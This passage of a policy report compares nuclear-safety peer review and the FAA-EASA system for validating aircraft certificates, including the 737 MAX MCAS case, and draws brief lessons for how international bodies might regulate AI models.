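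A state's main obligation under the convention is to report on how it has carried out every article. It submits this national report before each review meeting, normally every three years. The NRC prepared the latest US report with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body (NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026)). Other states send written questions, and groups of countries discuss each report at the meeting. The discussions are confidential, but the parties publish a summary they have all agreed on. If states disagree about what the convention means, they must consult each other at a meeting, and the convention provides no court or arbitrator.

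For the most recent meeting, in April 2026, states submitted 5,481 written questions and received answers to all but 79, according to the *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The country groups identified 164 challenges and made 57 suggestions. However, 11 of the 98 parties did not attend, 13 submitted no report and 33 asked no questions.

None of the 13 parties that failed to report, among them Benin, Bolivia and Mali, has a nuclear power plant, so these absences matter less than they might seem to. It was more troubling that China, which is building more reactors than any other country, reported late, and that Iran, which operates a reactor at Bushehr, has never joined.

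### The 2007 review of Japan's regulator

Peer review, in which experts from other countries examine a country's regulator or safety record but cannot overrule it, also takes place outside the convention. Under the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service, a government invites a team made up mostly of senior foreign regulators. The team compares the country's regulator with the IAEA standards and makes non-binding recommendations.

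One such team visited Japan in June 2007. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's nuclear plants. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission checked NISA's work and wrote safety guidelines.

The reviewers found Japan's legal framework comprehensive. They considered NISA effectively independent of the part of the ministry that promoted nuclear energy, but suggested that the law could make this clearer. They recommended that Japan clarify how NISA's role differed from the commission's, especially in writing safety guides. They also wanted NISA to plan its staffing better and to pay more attention to human and organisational causes of accidents.

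Japan left NISA inside the ministry, and no follow-up review took place before 2011. In 2008 engineers working for TEPCO, the company that operated Fukushima Daiichi, calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the site, far higher than the plant could withstand. TEPCO built no new defences against it and gave NISA the figure only on 7 March 2011. Four days later an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors, and more than 160,000 people had to leave nearby towns.

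The reviewers could hardly have discovered the tsunami problem, since they examined the regulator's organisation and procedures, not each plant's flood defences. Their judgment of NISA's independence is harder to defend. In 2012 an inquiry set up by Japan's parliament concluded that the regulators had come to serve the industry they supervised. Japan abolished NISA that September.

After Fukushima, governments agreed on an IAEA action plan that included stronger peer reviews and better preparation for emergencies, according to an IAEA brief (2022). States now also describe in their national reports under the convention how they have responded to peer reviewers' findings. But each government still decides whether to invite reviewers and whether to follow their advice.

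### The failed amendment of 2015

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to the convention's article on design and construction, Article 18. It would have required states to design and build plants with the aim of preventing accidents and limiting their consequences. The dispute was mainly about plants already in use. PreventionWeb's *US, Europeans row over post Fukushima nuclear safety step* quotes the draft as saying that "these objectives shall also be applied at existing plants" to identify and carry out suitable improvements.

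The United States lobbied against the amendment, and Russia also opposed it. According to Hibbs (2015), a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, countries with older reactors feared having to shut them down. The Japan Times (2015) reported that opponents also argued the amendment would stall in national parliaments. This argument had some merit, since an amendment would have bound only the countries that ratified it. Still, a slow treaty change would not have prevented governments from improving their plants in the meantime.

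The parties met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 to decide on the Swiss amendment. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador and later head of the IAEA, presided. According to the IAEA, when it became clear that the amendment could not win consensus, Grossi offered a declaration instead. The parties adopted the *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* unanimously and never voted on the amendment.

The declaration applies the Swiss objectives to new plants. For existing plants, states promise regular safety assessments aimed at the same objectives, and timely improvements where reasonably practicable. The promise is political and not legally binding, though Germany's environment ministry says states must report on how they put the principles into national rules.

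In ENSI's announcement, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, called the result a success for nuclear safety worldwide. But in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, he said that without the support of the major nuclear countries "the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide wasn't achieved".

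The European Union had already adopted a binding directive with a similar objective in July 2014. Its members also had to use that objective as a reference when improving existing plants. A smaller group of countries with shared institutions had accepted a rule that the convention's 77 parties could not agree on.

### Is peer pressure enough?

Supporters of the nuclear arrangement argue that voluntary commitments attract more countries than binding ones. Tonhauser compares a non-binding code on radioactive sources, such as those used in hospitals and industry, with the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The IAEA's members endorsed the code in 2003. Between then and 2009, 94 states promised to follow it, while only 10 joined the convention. The comparison is weaker than it looks because most countries with nuclear power had joined the convention before 2003, and many countries that use radioactive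 sources have no reactors. A political promise is also easier for a government to make than a treaty commitment.

The written questions are better evidence, because foreign specialists can ask a government how it has dealt with a known weakness, and the government nearly always answers. Countries have a selfish reason to take part, because an accident abroad can turn voters against reactors at home. Germany, for example, permanently closed eight of its reactors within months of the Fukushima accident. Confidential meetings may also encourage officials to admit problems they would hide from journalists.

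But peer pressure failed in Japan when the necessary change would have meant taking power from an influential ministry, and in 2015 several governments refused to be bound to costly improvements in old plants. The review meetings also put only mild pressure on governments, because each country belongs to the group that reviews it and the group agrees its conclusions by consensus. Peer pressure probably helps most where a regulator already wants to improve and needs ideas or domestic support. It is much less likely to sway a government that has decided to protect its industry.

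### When one country's approval is enough

Regulators do rely on foreign approvals of containers for shipping radioactive material, because the containers cross borders as aircraft do. The IAEA published its first transport regulations in 1961. Other international rules have since incorporated them and made them binding, including those of ICAO for air transport, those of the International Maritime Organization for shipping, and European agreements for road and rail.

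The regulations require stronger packages for more dangerous contents. For limited quantities of most materials, no authority has to approve the package design, but the designer or shipper must keep evidence that it complies. Larger quantities need a Type B package, which must withstand a nine-metre drop onto a hard surface, a fall onto a steel bar and thirty minutes in a fire at 800°C.

| Package design | Authorities that must approve it |
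|---|---|
| Type B(U), which meets all the standard requirements | The country where the design originated |
| Type B(M), which departs from some of them | The country of origin and every country the package enters or crosses |
| Designs for fissile material, above small exempt quantities | The country of origin and every country the package enters or crosses |

U and M stand for unilateral and multilateral approval. Countries that the package is only flown over do not need to give approval. A Type B(U) design has passed a complete set of tests that all the countries helped to write, so another regulator would learn little by repeating the review.

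A Type B(M) design may, for example, use a minimum temperature warmer than the standard −40°C, or rely on supervised venting to release pressure. The other countries on the route then need to decide whether that temperature suits their climate and whether their carriers can supervise the venting.

Fissile material, such as enriched uranium, can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, so even a fully standard package needs multilateral approval. The package's safety depends partly on how many are stored together and whether water could get in, so each regulator has reason to check the safety calculation, which a drop test cannot replace.

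For multilateral approval, a regulator may validate the original certificate without a full new review, for instance by adding an endorsement to it, much as an aviation authority validates a foreign type certificate. If it refuses, the package cannot travel through its country.

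## 2003 to 2025: how the FAA and EASA validate each other's type certificates

On 28 September 2003 the European Union's aviation agency, EASA, took over from member states the job of approving aircraft designs. It has since acted as the state-of-design authority for European products and validated designs from elsewhere.

National authorities kept most of the other tasks. They run the aircraft registers, issue certificates of airworthiness for individual aircraft, and approve factories on their territory, except for some that EASA approves itself. When an Italian airline buys a new type of American jet, EASA decides whether the design is acceptable, and Italy's authority decides whether that particular aircraft may fly.

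EASA is the closest thing in aviation to an international body that approves products for many countries at once. Its approvals have legal force because its members had already adopted common aviation law through the EU.

### The US-EU agreement

The United States had long dealt with each European government separately. The FAA's text of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community*, which replaced those arrangements, lists older agreements with 15 EU members, the earliest from 1957. These agreements differed in scope. For example, the FAA accepted supplemental type certificates from France only for French products, but accepted those from Germany for American products too.

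The two sides signed the new treaty in June 2008, and it came into force on 1 May 2011, according to EASA (2011). By then EASA had been approving European designs for more than seven years, while the older national agreements stayed in effect.

Under the treaty, each side accepts the other's findings of compliance and approvals, under conditions specified in the annexes, but generally does not have to accept the other's standards. Each side may choose its own level of safety and change its own rules, even if the other objects. It may also act immediately against a danger, provided it informs the other side within 15 days.

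The details are in the FAA and EASA's Technical Implementation Procedures. The current version, Revision 7, took effect on 18 November 2023, and the two agencies amended it on 10 June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page.

The agencies have gradually reduced how much the importing side examines. Revision 6, signed in September 2017, let them accept more approvals without technical involvement, according to AviTrader's *FAA and EASA update aviation safety agreement* (2017). A week after the signing, the FAA reissued its validation order for staff and stressed that validation "is not a recertification" of the original approval.

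The 2025 amendment by the FAA and EASA mainly simplified the paperwork for exported parts. It also created a short procedure for used light aircraft that arrive in Europe with an American modification whose designer cannot or will not apply for European approval. EASA can now approve such a modification for the individual aircraft only.

### Which route an approval takes

The FAA and EASA have three routes for recognizing each other's approvals. The route depends mainly on whether a project is "basic" or "non-basic" and whether it changes the type certificate or its data sheet, which records the design's certification basis and main limits.

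| Route | What qualifies | What the validating authority does | Time limit for its approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor changes, most repairs, and basic changes that leave the certificate and data sheet as they are | Nothing in advance, and it issues no certificate | None, because nobody applies |
| Streamlined validation | Basic changes that need a new or revised certificate or data sheet; some new piston engines and propellers | Checks that the application is complete and issues its own certificate | 15 working days for a change, 20 for a type certificate |
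| Technical validation | Non-basic projects, including every new aircraft design | Examines selected subjects, then issues its own certificate | None |

A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. A major change is basic unless it meets at least one of ten criteria in the FAA and EASA's procedures.

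A change is non-basic if it uses new technology, uses existing technology in a way that casts doubt on the assumptions behind it, or relies on a method of showing compliance that the two authorities have not agreed on before. Technology counts as new only if it is new to the validating authority as a whole, not just to the engineers assigned to the project.

A change is also non-basic if either authority needs a new special condition or exemption for it, or has to decide whether an alternative to the normal rule is equally safe. Further criteria cover effects on noise, emissions and crew training, and changes large enough for the certificating authority to class as "significant". The certificating authority may also class any other change as non-basic.

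The validating authority writes one of the criteria itself by publishing a list of safety emphasis items, which are subjects it wants to consider for every product of a certain class. An item may be a new rule that the authorities have little experience applying, or a rule they interpret differently enough to affect safety. It may also come from a risk analysis or a known unsafe condition.

The lists vary by partner. The FAA's *Transport Airplanes* page links to separate material for European, Brazilian, Chinese, Israeli and British designs. For Chinese designs, it includes areas for further technical confidence building. The FAA and EASA intend their lists for each other to shrink as they align their rules. Once an authority trusts its counterpart to apply one of its special methods correctly, it can move that item to a second list, whose items do not make a project non-basic.

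The applicant proposes a classification and the certificating authority verifies it. If the validating authority disagrees, it may mark the project for a later audit, but until then it must accept the classification. The certificating authority therefore has considerable influence over how much the validating authority sees. The arrangement avoids arguments at the start of each project, but it relies on the certificating authority to notice when something is new.

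Engineers can usually tell from the description of an aircraft modification which parts it affects. AI developers often cannot tell what a model update will affect, because a little extra training can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. Regulators who copied this system would probably have to test a model before they could say whether an update was basic.

### Acceptance and streamlined validation

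When the FAA approves a basic change to an American aircraft, it checks the change against both the American and the European certification basis. If the certificate and data sheet stay the same, the change also counts as approved in Europe. EASA receives no application, though it can ask for the data later.

The authorities rely on each other even more for repairs. The FAA approves an American repair under its own system, and EASA accepts it without anyone checking it against the European certification basis. This makes sense because a repair should restore a design that both authorities have already approved. A repair that needs new parts amounting to a design change does not qualify.

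Streamlined validation requires an application but no technical review. The certificating authority sends a description of the change, its own certificate, any changes to operating limits or maintenance instructions, and statements that the change is basic and that the product meets the validating authority's requirements. The validating authority checks that the package is complete and refers to the right certification basis, then issues its own certificate.

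Through the application for the second certificate, the validating authority learns of changes it needs to know about if a defect appears later or if crews need different training.

### How technical validation works

For a non-basic project, the certificating authority sends a much fuller package, which includes the criteria that made the project non-basic, the novel features, the planned methods of showing compliance, and every special condition and exemption. The validating authority acknowledges the application within ten working days and asks for missing information within thirty. It may conclude from the application alone that it does not need to review the project further.

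Otherwise, the validating authority writes a work plan that records its certification basis and lists the subjects it will examine. Only subjects that fall under the non-basic criteria may go on the list. If the validating authority adds others, the certificating authority should challenge them through the dispute procedure. For subjects not on the list, the certificating authority checks compliance with the validating authority's rules on that authority's behalf.

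The validating authority's specialists begin with familiarisation meetings, where they learn how the design works and how the company intends to show that it complies. They need a written justification and their managers' approval before they review any test report or similar document. The justification is normally that the subject is new to their authority and requires judgment, or that a product with similar features has had an accident. A new method of showing compliance does not by itself justify such a review.

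The validating authority's pilots usually fly a new aircraft too. They look for problems that nobody could have found before the aircraft flew, work out what training crews will need, and get to know the aircraft because their authority will have to deal with its later faults. They are not allowed to use these flights to repeat the certificating authority's tests.

When the validating authority has finished its review, it notifies the certificating authority in writing. The certificating authority completes its own certification and then formally states that the design complies with the validating authority's certification basis, including the requirements that the validating authority never examined. The validating authority then issues its own type certificate.

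A company can seek the two approvals one after the other or together. In a sequential project, the certificating authority has finished or nearly finished its own review before the company applies abroad. The company may then have to redesign a part or run new tests to meet a foreign rule that nobody had considered. In a concurrent project, both authorities take part during development. They can write joint papers on difficult issues, agree on a single certification basis that satisfies both sets of rules, or let the validating authority make some findings for both.

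The validating authority normally applies the airworthiness rules that were in force when the company applied to its home authority, so a company does not face newer ones just because it applies abroad later.

The authorities rely on each other less for noise and emissions. If a new design or a non-basic change affects these, the company must submit its test plans to the validating authority at least ninety days before testing. The validating authority approves the plans, sends its own staff or representatives to witness the tests, and reviews the reports. The authorities can agree to delegate some of these findings to each other.

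EASA's type certificates include minimum training requirements for pilots and maintenance staff, as well as data for flight simulators. The FAA's certificates do not, so EASA's experts usually review this material themselves. Similarly, a country that wanted an AI model tested for a risk that the certificating body ignored would have to do the testing itself.

### A business jet on all three routes

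Suppose an American company designs a business jet whose computers move surfaces on the wing to reduce the load from gusts. The company has made the wing lighter because it relies on these computers. The FAA's existing standards do not adequately cover a wing that depends on software to withstand gusts, so the FAA writes a special condition.

The company wants to sell the jet in Europe from the start, so it asks for a concurrent validation. Every new aircraft is non-basic, so EASA writes a work plan, which lists the gust system and any relevant safety emphasis items. If nothing about the brakes meets the criteria, the plan leaves them out, and the FAA checks them against European rules for EASA.

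The two authorities write a joint paper on how the company must show that the wing is safe when a computer fails. EASA's specialists want to read the failure analysis, so they explain why and get their manager's approval. EASA's pilots fly the jet. The FAA states that the design meets EASA's certification basis, and EASA issues its type certificate.

Two years later the company designs a heavier cabin and sells the new version under a different model name. The change is major because it affects the aircraft's weight and balance. But it is routine and meets none of the ten criteria, so the FAA classifies it as basic. Because the type certificate has to show the new name, the change takes the streamlined route. EASA issues the revised certificate within 15 working days of receiving a complete application.

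If the company had kept the old name and nothing on the certificate or data sheet had changed, EASA would have accepted the same cabin without an application, even though the engineering risk would have been identical. If the heavier cabin had required new gust software and an amended special condition, the project would have gone back to technical validation.

Finally, the company moves a reading lamp. This is a minor change, so it is approved under the FAA's system, and EASA accepts the approval without any review in Europe.

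### How the authorities check each other

The FAA and EASA audit accepted approvals and samples of streamlined projects. After issuing its certificate, the validating authority can request the complete file and check whether the change was basic. The authorities use the results to revise the lists of safety emphasis items, train staff and amend the procedures. They can also observe each other's internal quality audits, and each must report significant changes to its legal duties, organisation or use of delegated staff.

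Both authorities let manufacturers do some of the checking. The FAA authorises certain company employees to make findings for it, and EASA gives approved design organisations similar privileges. Under the treaty, each side treats these findings as if the other authority had made them itself. EASA may therefore be relying on the findings of an employee of the company that wants the certificate, an arrangement that was severely criticised after the 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019.

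A Certification Oversight Board of managers from both agencies supervises the system. The validating authority records how many basic projects it receives and how long each approval takes. For non-basic projects, it also records its staff's working hours and, for new type certificates, the hours its pilots fly and the number of new issues it raises. The board reviews the figures every year to see whether the validating authority is becoming less involved.

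The procedures do not require the board to publish these figures and contain no estimate of the hours or fees that validation saves. The firmest commitment to companies in them is the limit of 15 or 20 working days. The treaty says only that each side should try to keep fees reasonable and in proportion to the service.

The board's figures measure effort, which is a poor guide to safety. Working hours might fall because the two sets of rules have become more alike, or because specialists have stopped asking difficult questions. A more useful measure would compare later defects in subjects the validating authority examined with later defects in subjects it left to its counterpart. The list of required figures does not include this comparison.

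If project managers disagree, they refer the question to their superiors and eventually to the Certification Oversight Board. Each authority makes the final decision on what its own rules mean, as under the older bilateral agreements. The agencies can also take recurring problems to a group that includes the Canadian and Brazilian authorities, where all four can look for a common answer.

Under the treaty, disputes that the two agencies cannot settle go to a separate board co-chaired by the FAA and the European Commission. Each side has one vote, and decisions require consensus. If talks fail, either side can give 30 days' notice that it will stop accepting the disputed findings. Certificates issued earlier remain valid. This is much easier than ending a whole agreement.

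Regulators want to rely on each other even more. At a joint conference in Cologne in June 2025, the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities discussed a "roadmap to acceptance of each other's certificates", according to *Wrap-up Session* (Aron and Locke, 2025). They also gave examples of revised agreements meant to extend streamlined validation to more projects. A year later, the FAA and EASA again promised closer cooperation (EASA, 2026).

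### Correcting defects after approval

Both authorities still have work to do after a certificate is issued. If the authority of the state of design finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive and sends the other authority a copy. It also makes sure the other authority knows how many aircraft there are worldwide, whether parts are available, and roughly how much labour and money the correction will require. In an emergency, it warns the other authority before publishing the directive.

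The other authority then decides what to require for aircraft under its own jurisdiction, and normally issues a similar directive. For example, EASA issued a directive on 5 June 2025, and the FAA published a rulemaking document based on it in the Federal Register (2025) on 10 July.

The FAA might discover that the business jet's gust computers sometimes restart in flight and order owners to install new software. EASA would probably do the same. If EASA alone saw a danger and issued a directive, any later major change affecting that directive would be non-basic, so a disagreement about one defect can lead EASA to examine related changes more closely for years.

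An owner may want to correct a defect by a method other than the one in the directive. If the FAA approves the manufacturer's alternative for an American product, EASA automatically accepts it, as long as EASA had adopted the FAA's directive without changes. The FAA cannot automatically accept EASA's approvals, because its regulations require it to approve every alternative itself, but it gives full consideration to EASA's decision.

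Corrections also depend on someone remaining responsible for the design. The FAA and EASA will transfer a type certificate to another company only if that company accepts responsibility for the aircraft already in service. If a company surrenders its certificate, the authority of the state of design must look after the aircraft's continued safety until it finds a suitable new holder or revokes the certificate. If member states dissolved an international AI developer, there would be a similar gap in responsibility, and copies of any published weights could keep running.

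### CFM International: one engine, two home states

Validation normally starts with one home authority, but some products have two. CFM International, which makes jet engines for airliners, is a joint venture between GE in the United States and Snecma (now Safran Aircraft Engines) in France. The two companies agreed to form it in January 1974. Each designs, builds and supports its own share of the engine.

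The United States and France are joint states of design under the FAA and EASA's *Working Arrangement for CFM International SA* (2015), though the two governments could have chosen just one of their countries. The agencies signed the arrangement again without changes in 2018. A single company, CFM International SA in France, holds the type certificates and is responsible for the whole engine.

In 2005 EASA approved CFM as a design organisation. EASA quoted Patrick Goudou, then its executive director, as saying the approval showed that an American organisation working under the FAA's system could meet the European rules "without major difficulties".

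For a new engine, CFM prepares a checklist that covers both authorities' requirements. The FAA and EASA assign most items to one authority, and the other accepts its findings without further review. They oversee an item together if, for example, it involves new technology. They expect fewer joint items than in an ordinary validation, because they discuss new technology with CFM before the company applies.

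When only one authority has a requirement, it still tries to delegate the checking to whichever authority supervises the company doing the work. The FAA can therefore check GE's compliance with a rule that only EASA has.

Each authority then issues its own type certificate. Both certified the LEAP-1B, the engine of the Boeing 737 MAX, on 4 May 2016. CFM International's *CFM LEAP-1B achieves joint EASA / FAA certification* (2016) calls this "dual original certification", because neither agency was validating the other's certificate.

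The authorities also divide the approval of later changes. Both approve changes to the operating instructions, as well as major changes that may affect a limit on the data sheet, the permitted life of a part, an earlier airworthiness directive or the interchangeability of engines or components. The authority where the work originates approves other changes on behalf of both, against both certification bases.

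The FAA supervises GE's factories, and France's national authority, the DGAC, supervises Snecma's. The DGAC does this rather than EASA because the EU left supervision of such factories to its member states. Either company can assemble a complete engine using modules from the other, so the FAA and the DGAC exchange information about production problems and keep records of deviations available at both sites.

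The division of work is less clear when a defect appears. The FAA and EASA try to agree on what is unsafe and can delegate a decision to one of them, but their legal procedures sometimes prevent them from issuing identical airworthiness directives. According to EASA's *What are the applicable 'State of Design' ADs for CFM International*, both agencies publish directives for CFM engines and neither adopts the other's. Operators under European rules follow EASA's directives.

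CFM can ask other countries to validate either its American or its European certificate. The authority that led the validation in a country later answers that country's questions about mandatory corrections, so each country's regulator has one contact even though the engine has two home authorities.

The states behind an international AI developer could make a similar list of tasks and name one regulator for each, but they would find it harder to reproduce the conditions that make the CFM arrangement work. GE and Safran were each already subject to a capable regulator, and the authorities had supervised CFM together for decades before they signed the current text. Either authority can leave on three months' notice and keep its own certificate and its legal power over the companies in its territory. The sponsors of an AI developer outside national jurisdiction would have to create such powers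 when they founded it.

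## 2018 to 2026: three tests of trust between aviation authorities

Validation works only if the certificating authority understands the design it has approved. It also helps if both sides want about the same level of safety, and if neither government uses certificates as leverage in unrelated disputes. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the arrival of electric air taxis and a dispute over Gulfstream business jets have each put one of these conditions in doubt.

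### How MCAS passed certification

In June 2012 Boeing applied to the FAA and EASA to approve the 737-8, the first model of the 737 MAX family, as a change to a 1967 type certificate. Its larger engines affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), later flight tests showed that the aircraft could fly and land safely without MCAS. It needed the software only to comply fully with the rules on handling, such as those for approaching a stall.

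A vane on each side of the nose measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. MCAS used the reading from only one vane. If that vane wrongly showed a high angle, the software pushed the nose down, and after the pilots corrected this, it could reset and push again. In a summary of its own review, the FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabilizer as separate safety issues.

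Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It later extended the software to low-speed flight and increased the maximum stabilizer movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA about these changes, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

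The FAA had heard of MCAS only in passing. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that two lines of text in 482 slides mentioned it at a technical meeting in May 2012. Boeing presented it as a modification of an existing system that adjusts the stabilizer as speed changes. According to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, the FAA therefore did not treat it as an area of emphasis.

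Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" failure rather than a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" one, so the analysis it had to do was less rigorous. It also counted on pilots to react quickly. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds, but one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten in a simulator. According to Business Jet Traveler, a congressional committee found that Boeing had withheld this result, though no rule required the company to share it.

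Because Boeing was changing an approved design, the American Changed Product Rule and its European equivalent let it leave unaffected parts under older rules. The MAX's certification basis therefore mixed requirements from 1967 with much newer ones. Boeing kept the 737's older cockpit warnings, which used separate signals for separate systems, although the latest standard would have led it to install a centralised alerting system.

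### What EASA examined

EASA's specialists concentrated on new features that others had pointed out to them, difficult compliance questions and differences between European and American rules. They studied the engine installation, the electronically controlled wing spoilers, the new cockpit displays, false airspeed readings, cybersecurity and the rules for electrical wiring. But EASA later reported that nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to them as novel or critical. The FAA certified the 737-8 in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month.

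EASA's explanation accounts for MCAS but not for the other problems it missed. After the crashes, EASA's simulator sessions showed that the procedure for unreliable airspeed overloaded the crew. The later review also found that Boeing had not separated the stabilizer's control wires as the rules required, so damage to one bundle could move the stabilizer without a command. False airspeed readings and wiring had both been on EASA's original list of subjects, so a longer list would not have been enough by itself.

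### The crashes and the groundings

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737-8 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. One of its angle-of-attack sensors had given false readings. The same fault had appeared on the aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew switched off the stabilizer's electric motor and landed safely.

On 7 November Boeing warned airlines that a faulty sensor could push the nose down, and referred pilots to existing procedures. The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that day requiring airlines to add such procedures to the flight manual. EASA endorsed the directive and published it immediately. In December an internal FAA analysis, which a congressional committee disclosed a year later, estimated that the fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the software.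 The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737-8 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Shortly after take-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor showed 74.5 degrees while the right one showed 15.3. The crew switched off the stabilizer's motor, as the procedure required, but could not move the stabilizer with the manual wheel.

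The next day, China ordered its airlines to stop flying the 737-8. The FAA sent other authorities a notice about the changes it was reviewing and left the aircraft in service. On 12 March EASA suspended all MAX flights in Europe, including those by foreign airlines. Canada banned the aircraft from its airspace on 13 March. The FAA, which would normally have acted first, was among the last to act, grounding the aircraft later that day.

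### The Joint Authorities Technical Review

The FAA then invited other authorities to examine its work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had 28 members and a chair, Christopher Hart, who had led the US National Transportation Safety Board. The members came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of the members from the FAA had worked on certifying the MAX.

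Like the IAEA's peer reviews of nuclear regulators, this review was voluntary and its advice was not binding. But the team examined an individual product much more closely, spending two weeks going through certification documents and data that Boeing held, which importing authorities rarely get to do.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) makes twelve main recommendations. It concludes that Boeing and the FAA followed the Changed Product Rule, which worked well enough for separate changes but did not require anyone to analyse how all the changes interacted across the aircraft. Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete function in its submissions and did not consistently update its safety analyses as the design changed.

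The reviewers objected to how the FAA had supervised delegation, not to delegation itself, which most authorities use. The FAA had left a high percentage of the findings to Boeing employees, some of whom reportedly worked under undue pressure. The FAA office that oversaw them may have had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience of important technical aspects of the aircraft. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing's draft manual for pilots no longer described MCAS, so the FAA board that decides on training was not fully aware of the system.

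Hart's covering letter questioned the more basic assumption that an aircraft is safe if it complies with every requirement. As systems become more complex, they may interact in ways that no rule foresees, so a compliant aircraft can still be unsafe. Regulators of AI models would have this problem from the start, since they have far fewer settled requirements to check.

The review team met for only four weeks in total, and its members did not have to agree on the recommendations. The team lacked the expertise to judge whether maintenance training was adequate. The FAA said it would not use the review to decide when the MAX could fly again.

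Later American investigations reached similar conclusions. In February 2021 the inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed established processes, but that limits in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. The FAA accepted all 14 resulting recommendations. The inspector general was still not sure that the agency's oversight could detect future safety problems at Boeing, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

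### EASA's separate review

Within days of the grounding, EASA set four conditions for letting the MAX fly again, as MRO Business Today reported. Investigators had to understand both accidents sufficiently, EASA had to approve Boeing's changes and make them mandatory, EASA had to complete its own extended design review, and pilots had to receive adequate training.

The extended review went beyond MCAS to the autopilot, cockpit displays, warnings and everything else connected with the flight controls. EASA's pilots tested several failures in Boeing's engineering simulator, and some results differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA found no further unsafe condition in these tests, but it found that Boeing had paid far too little attention to how crews behave. It concluded that the weaknesses in how Boeing had developed MCAS "were not an isolated case".

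EASA had good reason to run its own tests. Senate Commerce Committee staff later concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during recertification. But the pandemic restricted EASA pilots' access to the simulator, and for one type of failure the agency relied partly on tests by the American, Canadian and Brazilian authorities.

EASA also decided not to adopt the FAA's directive of 20 November 2020 and issued its own (EASA, 2021). Both authorities required new flight-control software, rewiring and pilot training. The new software prevents a single false sensor reading from causing a nose-down movement that the crew cannot easily correct. EASA added a ban on certain high-precision approaches, because simulator tests had not fully shown that they were safe after a sensor failure. It also let pilots disconnect a stall warning that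 would not stop. A separate EASA safety directive covered foreign airlines flying the MAX to, from or within the EU (EASA, 2021).

| Authority | Stopped MAX flights | Allowed them again |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 |
| EASA | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 |
| FAA | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

Brazil cleared the aircraft soon after the FAA. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023, more than a year after their regulator set conditions for its return.

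### Did validation fail, or did it limit the damage?

Validation clearly failed in the sense that EASA's approval added no protection against MCAS between March 2017 and the first crash. But a complete second certification might not have succeeded either. The FAA had more access to Boeing than EASA did, and it also misunderstood the system. A second authority would also have been unable to read any document that Boeing did not submit. EASA might have found the fault by asking for the safety analysis of everything that could move the stabilizer, or by feeding a false sensor reading into a simulator. It later did this kind of work, but by then it knew what had gone wrong, and it had 20 months.

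Defenders of independent authorities can point to March 2019, when China and EASA grounded the aircraft one or two days before the FAA did. The FAA might have grounded it anyway as more evidence arrived from Ethiopia. But if the FAA had taken weeks, an importing authority that had to wait for the state of design could not have protected passengers in the meantime.

The months between the crashes are the strongest evidence against relying on that independence, because they show that the legal power to stop a product is of little use to an authority that does not know how dangerous the product is. Every foreign authority could have grounded the MAX after the Lion Air accident, but EASA endorsed the FAA's directive the day it appeared. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later recommended that the FAA share safety information with other countries as fully as possible after an accident.

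Independent review was probably most useful after the grounding, when EASA had time, its own test results and a company that needed its approval. A national AI regulator that relied on an international body would be in a position similar to EASA's. The right to see the developer's internal test results and run its own tests would probably protect the public better than a second certificate based on the same summary.

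### New rules and the later MAX models

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA more information about safety-critical systems and tightens the FAA's control over company employees who make compliance findings on its behalf. It also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10 by then. Congress exempted them but required safety improvements across the MAX fleet in return.

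The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, according to Reuters' *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker* (2026), and the MAX 10 on 20 October. According to Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026), the MAX 10 is the first commercial aircraft to go through the full requirements of the 2020 law. The MAX 10's test programme included nearly 1,000 flights. But the FAA approved it by amending the existing type certificate, so the newest 737 is still legally a derivative of the 1967 design.

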